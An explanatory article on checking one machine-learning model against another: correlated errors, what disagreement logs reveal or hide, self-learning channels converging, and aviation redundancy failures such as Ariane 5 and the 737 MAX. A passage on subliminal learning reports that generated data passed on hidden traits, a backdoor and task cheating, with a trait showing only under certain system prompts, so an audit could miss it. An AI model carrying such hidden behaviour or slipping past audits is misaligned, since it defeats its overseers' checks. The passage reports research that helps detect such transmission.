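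Data sets with different names can contain the same material. Two developers who each collect text from the public web will both collect the most widely copied pages, including any mistakes in them. Models can also share a base, which is a network already trained on general data that developers adapt to their own task. Two carmakers that start from the same base inherit its weaknesses even if they never exchange road images.

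The simulator results suggest that sharing parts may make detectors' errors more correlated. FCOS and RetinaNet are different detectors, but both use a type of network called ResNet-50 to extract features from the image. Of the six detectors that Nagao and Machida paired with FCOS, RetinaNet had the highest estimated error correlation with it, at about 0.4. The other five ranged from 0.2 to about 0.3. With seven detectors this could be a coincidence, and a builder would have to swap the shared part and measure again to find out.

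Finally, some situations are missing from every data set, and how builders obtain different data matters most for these. If a hazard appears in one of every million road images, a random set of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Two separate sets of that size from the same source have an 82% chance of both lacking it, the same as a single set of 200,000. Splitting images from one source between two models therefore does not make rare cases more likely to be included.

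A second data source can supply examples of a hazard that is rare or missing in the first. If the hazard appears in one of every 10,000 images from another country, a set of 100,000 images from there will contain about ten examples, so the hazard won't necessarily be hard for both the model trained on that set and the model trained on the first source.

A second type of sensor can detect things that the first cannot. In thick fog, a camera image may contain no trace of a pedestrian, so a second camera model will miss the pedestrian too, even if its training images came from a different country, but a radar may still receive an echo. Models that use different sensors can still share label errors. If people draw boxes on the lidar data and software transfers them to the camera images, anyone they overlook will be unlabeled in both training sets.

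Most tests cannot detect gaps that all the data sets share, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. In the railway study, all the test images came from videos of one Norwegian line, which also supplied many of the training images. All three networks could fail on a kind of track that the line does not have, and the test would not reveal it. To find such failures, testers need images from a source that none of the models was trained on.

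## What disagreement between models can tell a supervisor

In the image experiments, researchers knew the right answers and could count how often two models were wrong together. When a system is in use, nobody knows the right answer at the time of the decision, but a system with two channels can still record every disagreement. If a question has one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers have used this to pick out cases for a person to check and to estimate how often models are wrong.

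### Sending disagreements to a person

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues proposed adding a second, separately trained system to an existing one and calling in a person whenever the two disagree. They tested this on about 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the neural network ResNet-50 as the main system and an older design, VGG-16, as the second. The two systems' best guesses differed on 11,645 images (23.3%), which would go to a person.

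| Arrangement | Best guess wrong | Right label not among the five best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no person | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Person checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Person checks the disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Combining the two networks barely helped, but their disagreements were a good guide to which images a person should review. Fridman and colleagues did not test this with a real person and assumed that the reviewer would always be right. On the disputed images, ResNet-50's five best guesses missed the right label 22.2% of the time, so a reviewer with a higher error rate would make the system less accurate. A reviewer who was wrong on 5% of these images would raise the overall five-guess error from 2.8% to about 4.0%.

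For the remaining 10.7% of images in the best-guess column, both networks gave the same wrong answer. When the networks agreed, they were wrong about one time in seven. Both had learned from the same images, so a pair trained on different data might have done somewhat better.

The second experiment used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane. Fridman and colleagues trained a second network on 420 hours of driving under Autopilot and compared the two systems' steering angles over one-second windows. They used this comparison to predict "disengagements", in which the driver took back control or Autopilot handed it over. Their data contained 6,500 disengagements. When they sampled windows evenly from disengagement periods and other driving, the comparison classified 90.4% of them correctly.

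On the road, disengagements are much rarer than in that sample. The researchers counted six seconds around each one, so 6,500 of them add up to about 11 of the 420 hours. If the comparison is wrong 9.6% of the time in both disengagement periods and ordinary driving, it would raise an alarm during about 10 hours of the former and 39 hours of the latter. Four-fifths of the alarm time would be false. A disengagement also doesn't necessarily mean that Autopilot made an error, since a driver may take over to leave the motorway. Because the second network learned from Autopilot's steering, it would probably copy any mistake that Autopilot made regularly.

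One language model can check another's answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the second model rated its words. They scored this signal by the chance that a random wrong answer is rated more improbable than a random right one, so a useless signal would score 0.5. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be much more accurate than the first.

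Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two takes more computation but can work much better. On school mathematics problems, this comparison scored 0.90, while the signal that needs less computation scored 0.62. That signal failed when the models had the same gaps. For one pair of almost equally accurate models answering trivia questions, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. All the models were small by current standards, so these scores may not carry over to the largest ones.

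### What a pair's disagreement rate implies

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and their error rates are a and b. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate is

d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

If two models make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the questions. A supervisor who observed 18% disagreement and knew that the models were equally accurate and better than chance could infer the 10% error rate without any labels.

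If the models' errors are not independent, the formula becomes d = a + b − 2j, where j is the share of questions on which both are wrong. Shared errors reduce disagreement, so a supervisor who still assumes independence will think both models are better than they are. In the next table, each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and only the correlation between their errors changes.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong on | They disagree on | Error rate a supervisor would infer for each |
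|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, which several of the image experiments exceeded, the supervisor would underestimate each model's error rate by half. The supervisor would estimate that both models are wrong together 0.22% of the time (0.047 × 0.047), when the true figure is 5.5%.

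### Three or more classifiers

With three classifiers there are three disagreement rates, one for each pair, and three unknown error rates. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), showed that this is enough for an exact solution if the errors are independent and every classifier does better than chance. Under independence,

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

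where d₁₂ is the disagreement rate of classifiers 1 and 2, and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Suppose the pairs disagree on 14% (1 and 2), 23% (1 and 3) and 26% (2 and 3) of questions. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.81, so classifier 1 is wrong on 5% of questions. The same steps give 10% and 20% for the others.

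They tested this on a system that reads web pages and decides, for example, whether a phrase names a river. Its classifiers used different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs near the phrase. Estimates that assumed the classifiers made errors independently were off by an average of 2.82 percentage points, and some were impossible values. Although they used different evidence, pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as that assumption predicts.

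The researchers then dropped the assumption that the classifiers err independently. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might be wrong together, but their agreement rates provide only 11 equations. Many solutions therefore fit, and the method picks the one in which errors are closest to independent. This reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.49 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories tested. On a second task, using brain scans, the estimates were off by about 4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

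Choosing the least dependent solution still assumes something about shared errors. If four classifiers always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the least dependent solution is that none of them is ever wrong.

In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) calls the three-classifier solution a mistake. Suppose half the phrases name rivers, and two classifiers are each wrong on 2% of the rivers and 18% of the other phrases. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 1.64% of all phrases instead of the 1% the formula requires. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, which arises here because one group is harder than the other. The solution is correct under the condition Platanios and colleagues state, but Corrada-Emmanuel's objection shows that real classifiers will seldom meet it.

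### Two training runs of the same network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks of the same design to classify small photographs, and found that the two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. When trained on separate images, the networks were each wrong on 34.1% of test images and disagreed on 35.4%. When they were trained on the same images in a different order, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Two networks with the same error rate could in principle disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate.

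Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals, on average, the rate at which a single run is wrong, if the training procedure is *calibrated*. Consider all the images that 90% of training runs would label "cat" and 10% "dog". Calibration means that 90% of these images really are cats and 10% are dogs. Two runs picked at random give different labels with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A single run is wrong if it says "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which also has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9. The two probabilities are equal for every other split of the votes too, so the rates are equal across all images.

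If two yes-or-no models disagree on 10% of cases, the calibration rule gives an error rate of 10%, and the independence formula gives about 5%. The 10% figure implies that each model shares half its errors with the other. The calibration rule was also roughly right for the two ImageNet networks above, which disagreed on 23.3% of images and were wrong on 25.2% and 29.0%.

A supervisor cannot confirm calibration without labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because anyone who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. They also tested 25 networks and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and even worse on images from a different source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, but calibration does not fully explain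 this pattern or guarantee that it will continue.

### When conditions change

A supervisor most needs an estimate of a model's error when the inputs no longer resemble the test data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large general image set, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. It did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

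Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how far such estimates miss. Across ten changes of data, treating the agreement rate as the accuracy was wrong by an average of 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the change. They proposed a correction that uses several networks:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new data.
2. Plot one against the other. After a standard rescaling, the points often fall on a straight line.
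3. When they do, the networks' accuracies fall on nearly the same line, so each network's known accuracy on the old data gives an estimate for the new data.

On the eight changes where the line appeared, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 points. On the other two, which involved images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, it was about 5 points. The supervisor can check without labels whether the agreement points form a line, which gives some warning of when not to trust the estimate. But the link between the two lines is an empirical finding, and it held only for neural networks. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions for a similar link, but only in a simplified mathematical model.

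A cautious supervisor may prefer an upper limit on the error rate to a best estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that earlier label-free estimates were least reliable when the error was highest. Their method searches for a second model that agrees with the deployed one on old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data, and treats that disagreement as the worst case. The limit held in nearly all their tests. But *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that if the search misses the model that disagrees most, the limit comes out too low and the true error can exceed it.

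### Reading a log of disagreements

A log does support one firm conclusion about error: the two models' error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate, because d = a + b − 2j and j cannot be negative. If two models disagree on 2% of loan applications, at least one of them is wrong on 1% or more. This holds however strongly their errors depend on each other, provided that each case has one right answer and the comparator ignores harmless differences. The actual total can be much higher than this minimum. The ImageNet networks disagreed on 23.3% of images, while their error rates added up to 54.2%.

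A supervisor can also use the log to detect changed conditions quickly. If two models normally disagree on 2% of cases, 1,000 unrelated cases should produce about 20 disagreements, give or take four or five. If the rate doubles, the next 1,000 will produce about 40, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The supervisor would see this increase long before anyone learned which loans had defaulted. The increase alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be a faulty sensor, a new kind of applicant or an update to one model. A fall in disagreement is harder to interpret, because the models may have improved or, especially if they keep learning, may have come to share more mistakes.

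Errors that both models make in the same way do not appear in the log. To find them, someone has to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed. By the 3/p rule, finding no errors in 300 such cases gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong, reviewers would have to check 30,000 cases and be more reliable than the system they were checking.

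## What happens when the models keep learning

A test of how often two models fail together applies only to the versions tested. If either model then learns from new cases, how often the updated pair fails together is unknown. Even an update that improves one model can make the pair less safe, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations.

Suppose two models screen 10,000 bags a day at an airport and both update every night, so each pair of versions screens only 10,000 bags. Even if staff opened every bag and never found both models wrong about the same one, the 3/p rule would only support a coincident failure rate below about one in 3,300. To support a rate below one in 100,000, the airport would have to leave both models unchanged for 30 days. A supervisor can approve a frozen pair based on such a test, but if the models change every night, the results always come from an earlier pair.

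### How channels grow alike

Builders can make two models different before deployment, but once the models work together in one system, they may learn from the same operating data, their joint decisions, or each other's outputs.

In this example, two models start with 100,000 training cases each and share none. Every year the builder collects 100,000 new cases from operation and adds all of them to both training sets. The table compares this with giving each model a different half of the new cases.

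| After | Cases per model if both get all new cases | Share in common | Cases per model if each gets half | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200,000 | 50% | 150,000 | 0% |
| 2 years | 300,000 | 67% | 200,000 | 0% |
| 3 years | 400,000 | 75% | 250,000 | 0% |

A rising share of common data is a warning sign, but it does not measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, errors were strongly correlated even when the networks had no training images in common. Common data can also reduce coincident failures. If the new cases include correctly labelled overturned lorries, both models may stop missing them. But a single common batch with wrong labels might give both models the same error, even if it makes up only 1% of each training set.

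Learning from joint decisions is riskier, because the system then supplies its own labels. Suppose two yes-or-no models are each wrong on 10% of cases and both wrong on 5.5%, so they disagree on 9%. A person settles the disagreements correctly, and the system records every agreed answer as correct. If both models learn these labels perfectly, each corrects the 4.5% of cases where it alone was wrong but stays wrong on the 5.5% where both were. The models then never disagree, so their disagreement log looks like that of two perfect models, even though wrong answers still get through on the same 5.5% of cases.

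Training three models on their majority vote can teach a model that was right the wrong answer. If the models are independently wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, the vote is wrong on 2.8%. One model is right in nearly all of those cases, and all three are wrong on only 0.1% of all cases. If every model learns the majority's answers, all three end up wrong on the full 2.8%.

Labels from later events avoid this problem if the events don't depend on the decision. A car usually gets a clearer view of a distant object as it drives closer, and the builder can use that view to label the earlier image. A bank gets no such evidence about applicants it rejected. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this kind of feedback loop.

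### Networks that train each other

Researchers have also deliberately had models learn from each other. In co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, two classifiers start with a few labelled examples and label further examples for each other. Each classifier uses different information about the same item. For a web page, one might use the words on the page while the other uses the words in links that point to it.

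The method depends on the two classifiers using different kinds of information from the start. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) explains that each kind must be sufficient for the task and that the two kinds must be independent. If they are independent, one classifier's mistakes act like random noise for the other and do limited harm; otherwise, the second classifier can learn the first one's systematic mistakes.

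Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, adapted the idea to training data with many wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn simple, correct patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so early in training, an example that fits a network's predictions well probably has the right label. Their method trains two networks of the same design from different random starting values:

1. Both networks process the same small batch of examples.
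2. Each network selects the examples that fit its own predictions best.
3. Each network learns from the examples that the other selected.
4. Over the first ten passes through the data, both gradually reject more examples, until the share they reject equals the estimated share of wrong labels.

In co-teaching, two networks select training examples for each other, so a network's selection mistakes don't go straight back into its own training. Han and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after changing 45% of each digit's labels to a particular wrong digit. Ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, a single network that selected its own examples reached 80.9%, and co-teaching reached 87.6%. With 20% of labels changed at random, co-teaching reached 97.3%, but a method that estimates the pattern of label errors reached 98.8%.

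In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small networks on digits in ten separate runs. Under co-teaching, the distance between the two networks' output probabilities shrank as training went on. The networks differed at first mainly because of their random starting values, and once that difference was gone, the pair worked like one network selecting its own examples.

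To keep the networks from becoming alike, Yu and colleagues had both discard every example on which their predictions matched before the exchange, so they learned only from disagreements. Yu and colleagues report that this version, Co-teaching+, made the trained models much more robust to wrong labels than many earlier methods did. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* also concludes that the networks need some disagreement, but describes training on disagreements as slower and less stable.

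In Han and colleagues' test with 45% wrong labels, an older method that trained two networks on the examples they disagreed about, without filtering out suspicious labels, reached only 58.0% accuracy, barely better than ordinary training. Many of those examples have wrong labels, so the networks can stay different and still learn errors.

These methods aim to make networks accurate, but a cross-check needs networks that don't share errors. Training on disagreements discards every example on which both networks give the same wrong answer, which is the kind of error a comparator cannot detect. The distance between two networks' outputs could therefore stay large while the networks still shared their most dangerous errors.

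### Traits hidden in generated data

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote, so two channels could influence each other even if they have no training examples in common. In 2025, a group led by Alex Cloud reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for an animal such as the owl and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often named the same animal as its favourite.

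Cloud's group found subliminal learning only when teacher and student had the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal its teacher favored, and the median increase in probability in those cases.

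| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting values nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a different base model greatly weakened the effect but did not rule it out. In one run where the two models shared neither starting values nor data order, the increase was 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker effect. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Numbers generated under the trait therefore fit the direction best in the model that produced them.

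Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that conclusion. When they used 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model named the cat 87% of the time after training with the smallest add-on and 3% after training of the whole model. With far more data, however, training the whole model could also pass on the preference. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a small model.

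Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the instructions placed before a conversation. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 98% of answers under those same instructions, 13% without any instructions, and 1% under instructions that called it Qwen. Before training, the model named the wolf in 9% of answers. An auditor who tested the student under different instructions would have missed the trait almost completely.

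Naming an animal is not a safety failure, and these experiments did not measure how often two models are wrong on the same input. *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer to the concern, reporting that generated data also passed on a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the result was sensitive to the exact set-up. These findings mean that the builder of a cross-check needs to know which model generated or labelled each training set, and that model's base model, as well as comparing the sets' contents.

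### Keeping the channels apart

A builder can freeze one channel as a reference. This works best with the simple kind of checker that Littlewood and Rushby analysed, because learning in the main channel cannot create a fault in a checker that has none. In the earlier example of a driving network with such a checker, if learning made the network ten times worse, the bound on the system's failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. The supervisor needs new evidence about the main channel, but not about how often both channels fail together.

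A frozen neural network gives weaker protection, since its errors may coincide with the other model's new ones. It still makes the disagreement log easier to read, because any change in disagreement on a stored set of inputs must come from the channel that learns. But a frozen network does not adapt. According to ONR's study, systems that learn continuously adjust more easily to new surroundings and can improve with operators' feedback.

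Separate data streams let both channels learn without using the same cases. The evidence that this reduces coincident failures is weak. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, separate training images lowered the correlation but not the number of joint errors. Separation also means that a rare hazard may appear in only one stream, so only one model can learn to recognise it. That may be enough if the system acts on either alarm, but not if both must agree. If the labels come from joint decisions, both streams can still contain the same mistakes.

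Staggered updates change one channel at a time, so a faulty update cannot reach both at once. If disagreement jumps after an update, engineers know which channel to examine first. The case for staggering rests on engineering logic. Staggering only delays convergence, because a second model that receives the same data a month after the first ends up with the same training set.

Labelled audits can catch the shared errors that disagreement logs miss. For self-learning models, the labels have to come from outside the system, and reviewers have to repeat the audit as the models change. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants that both models reject and record who repays. The bank loses money when these borrowers default, but it gets repayment data that it couldn't collect if it always followed the models' decisions.

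Measuring coincident failure again after each update gives the most direct evidence, and a stored test set can reduce the labeling this requires. Suppose the builder keeps a million cases and updates only one model. If the update changes that model's answer on 1,000 of them, any new coincident failure must be among those 1,000, so reviewers don't have to label the rest. Even before any labeling, the builder knows that the pair's failure rate on this set has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points. That limit is too loose for a target such as one in 100,000, which is a hundred times smaller.

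The stored cases must resemble current use. Neither model should learn from them, because doing so may make the pair less diverse, as in Popov and Littlewood's work on debugging. The method also requires distinct versions to compare. A model that changes with every case has none unless the builder groups its changes into releases, which turns it into a series of frozen models.

Periodic restoration replaces a running model with a known-good copy at regular intervals. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025). The car used three sizes of the same object detector, and while all three were running, it accepted a result only if at least two agreed. In runs of about 30 seconds, the researchers corrupted the detectors' parameters one after another, about eight seconds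 apart on average. The car had no collisions in 40 runs with a restoration every three seconds, but collided in 33 of 40 without the regular restorations.

On one route, collisions became more common as the interval between restorations grew. Of the five runs at each setting, none had a collision at three seconds, one did at five, two at seven and three at nine. Without regular restorations, four of the five runs ended in a collision.

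Wen and colleagues also used a mathematical model, with error rates measured on traffic signs, to compare different numbers of networks.

| Networks | Reliability without regular restoration | Reliability with it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Under these assumptions, regularly restoring one network helped more than adding two networks without restoration. Two networks scored higher than three because a two-network system can withhold an answer when its networks disagree, and the calculation doesn't count that as an error.

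The study is only indirect evidence about learning. Wen and colleagues damaged the models suddenly and artificially, while harmful learning may be gradual and push all the models in the same direction. They also assumed that the voter and the restoration mechanism never fail. Restoring a self-learning model removes useful learning along with harmful learning. If the builder restores both channels to versions that engineers tested together, the old test results apply to the pair again, provided that operating conditions have not changed.

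### Rules on changes after approval

In the United States, medical device makers can get future changes to an AI model authorised in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the maker applies to sell the device. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications will still need a new submission.

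According to MedTech Dive, the FDA wants each planned change to be specific and verifiable. The maker should state whether updates will be automatic and whether they will be the same on every device or vary by hospital or patient. A plan can cover automatic updates, but open-ended learning is a poor fit for one because the maker has to describe the changes beforehand. Updates that vary by hospital would also complicate a cross-check, because each hospital could end up with a different pair of models.

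The FDA's plans cover a device, which may contain one model or several. If both channels are in one device, the maker can include a test of coincident failures in its plan, but none of the three recommended parts specifically covers them. If a hospital uses one company's device to check another's, each company can update its device under its own plan, and neither plan necessarily covers the two devices together.

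The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law for machinery such as industrial robots, but does not cover aircraft or most road vehicles. Its requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

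The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Under the regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so the term excludes learning that the manufacturer planned.

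These duties apply to a machine's whole control system, including any pair of channels inside it. If learning made both channels miss the same worker, the manufacturer could not defend the system by showing that each channel had improved separately. But the sections on control systems do not require anyone to measure how often two channels fail together, so a manufacturer could break the rule without knowing it. The required records would help investigators after an accident. Machines must keep, for five years, a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and self-evolving machines must keep data on their software's safety decisions for one year. If both channels are part of the safety software, the log can show which two versions were running together when the accident happened.

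## The record of systems in service

Airliners and rockets have carried redundant computers for decades. After an accident, investigators can often use recorded data to work out what each channel measured, what the system compared and how it responded. The aircraft and rocket described here ran conventional software, but learned models could fail together in similar ways.

### A backup that was a copy

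The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It had two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, and their hardware and software were identical. One was active while the other ran as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if it detected that the active unit had failed.

The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a failed number conversion. Each inertial reference unit converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded the limit and both units shut down. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit followed one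 72-millisecond cycle later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, causing it to swing the engine nozzles to their limits.

The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception, meaning an operation that the processor cannot complete. That rule makes sense if a chip fails at random and the other unit is healthy. Here both units were physically sound, but both shut down because of an error in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off.

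A separately written program in the standby might have saved the rocket. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them, so another team could well have protected this one. But that team would probably have worked from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The European Space Agency's summary, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, includes complete tests with realistic data and a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data, neither of which requires a second program.

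### Different computers, same sensors

Airbus gave the A320 family flight-control computers of different designs, so that one software error should not disable them all. Each aircraft has seven of these computers, of three types. Two of the types can move the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. Different companies originally built these two types, using different processors and software. Inside each of these computers, a command channel calculates the movement and a monitoring channel checks it. If the two disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

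The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three lanes that use different makes of processor. All nine lanes run the same source program, translated by different compilers. This protects against a fault in one type of processor or compiler, but an error in the source program would be in every lane.

Dissimilar computers do not prevent every wrong command. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched nose-down in cruise for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a report by France's accident investigator, the BEA, this probably happened during a switch between two elevator-aileron computers. EASA (2026) attributes the underlying problem to a susceptibility that a software update had introduced in one of the onboard computers. EASA warned that, in the worst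 case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Redundancy may explain why the JetBlue event was so short.

Dissimilar computers also cannot correct a wrong measurement that all of them receive. On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors were all the same model. These sensors are small vanes that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. Eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze in position and kept reporting about 4.5 degrees, while sensor 3 still worked.

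The elevator-aileron computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both passed, the computers used only those two for further calculations. Above a certain angle, the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. That angle falls as the aircraft flies faster. At 8:03:52 it was 4.2 degrees, slightly below the frozen readings, so when the crew disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain had to pull the stick fully back to stop the descent, and the aircraft levelled off roughly 4,000 feet lower.

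The computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, at 8:04:54. The aircraft had already been descending for about a minute, so the rejection did not start the dive. But the comparison was biased towards the two frozen sensors, because when two of three sensors give the same wrong reading, the correct one is twice as far from the average as they are. If the true angle had dropped to 1.5 degrees, for example, the frozen sensors would still have read 4.5 and the average would have been 3.5. Sensor 3 would have been 2 degrees from the average and each frozen sensor only 1 degree.

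The aircraft's fault display misled people too. It showed a fault in sensor 3, and technicians on the ground, who were exchanging text messages with the crew, first suggested turning off that sensor's data unit if necessary. The crew did so, saw no change and turned it back on. The technicians then looked at the readings and realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. At 8:59 the crew turned off the second sensor's data unit, which disabled the stall protection, so they no longer had to hold the stick back. Within five weeks of the incident, EASA made a similar emergency procedure mandatory, requiring pilots in this situation to turn off two of the three data units.

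The same fault preceded the 2008 crash of an A320 off Perpignan, which killed all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered sensors 1 and 2 during a rinse three days earlier and later froze. The frozen sensors kept the stall protection from working when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it, so the common-cause failure that produced a false alarm in the other aircraft led to a missed hazard in this one.

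### The 737 MAX: from one sensor to two

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a control function called MCAS acted on the reading from only one. MCAS adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022).

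The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, for the rest of the flight. A light alerts the pilots, and the airline must repair the system before the next flight. The software also compares the outputs of the two flight-control computers and stops erroneous commands to the stabiliser.

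Some pilots' representatives and victims' families wanted three sensor values, so that the system could exclude a bad one and keep working. The FAA answered that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, and that its rules require a function to survive a single failure only if safe flight depends on it. MCAS uses two channels and shuts down if they disagree, which is suitable because switching it off is safe. The A321 incident is another reason not to expect too much from a third sensor of the same kind. According to FlightGlobal, EASA later accepted a design with two sensors and extra monitoring, and acknowledged that there was "no formal requirement" for a third.

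The FAA's answers to public comments show how the new software responds to different faults.

| Sensor fault | Response |
|---|---|
| A bird breaks off one vane, which then reads high | The readings differ, and the software disables MCAS |
| The second vane breaks later in the flight | MCAS is already off |
| One sensor's circuit fails in a way the system detects | MCAS continues with the other sensor for that flight |
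| The readings differ by less than 5.5 degrees | MCAS continues; the FAA tested this and found it safe |
| Both sensors fail at once and read similarly high | The comparison detects nothing, and MCAS activates once |

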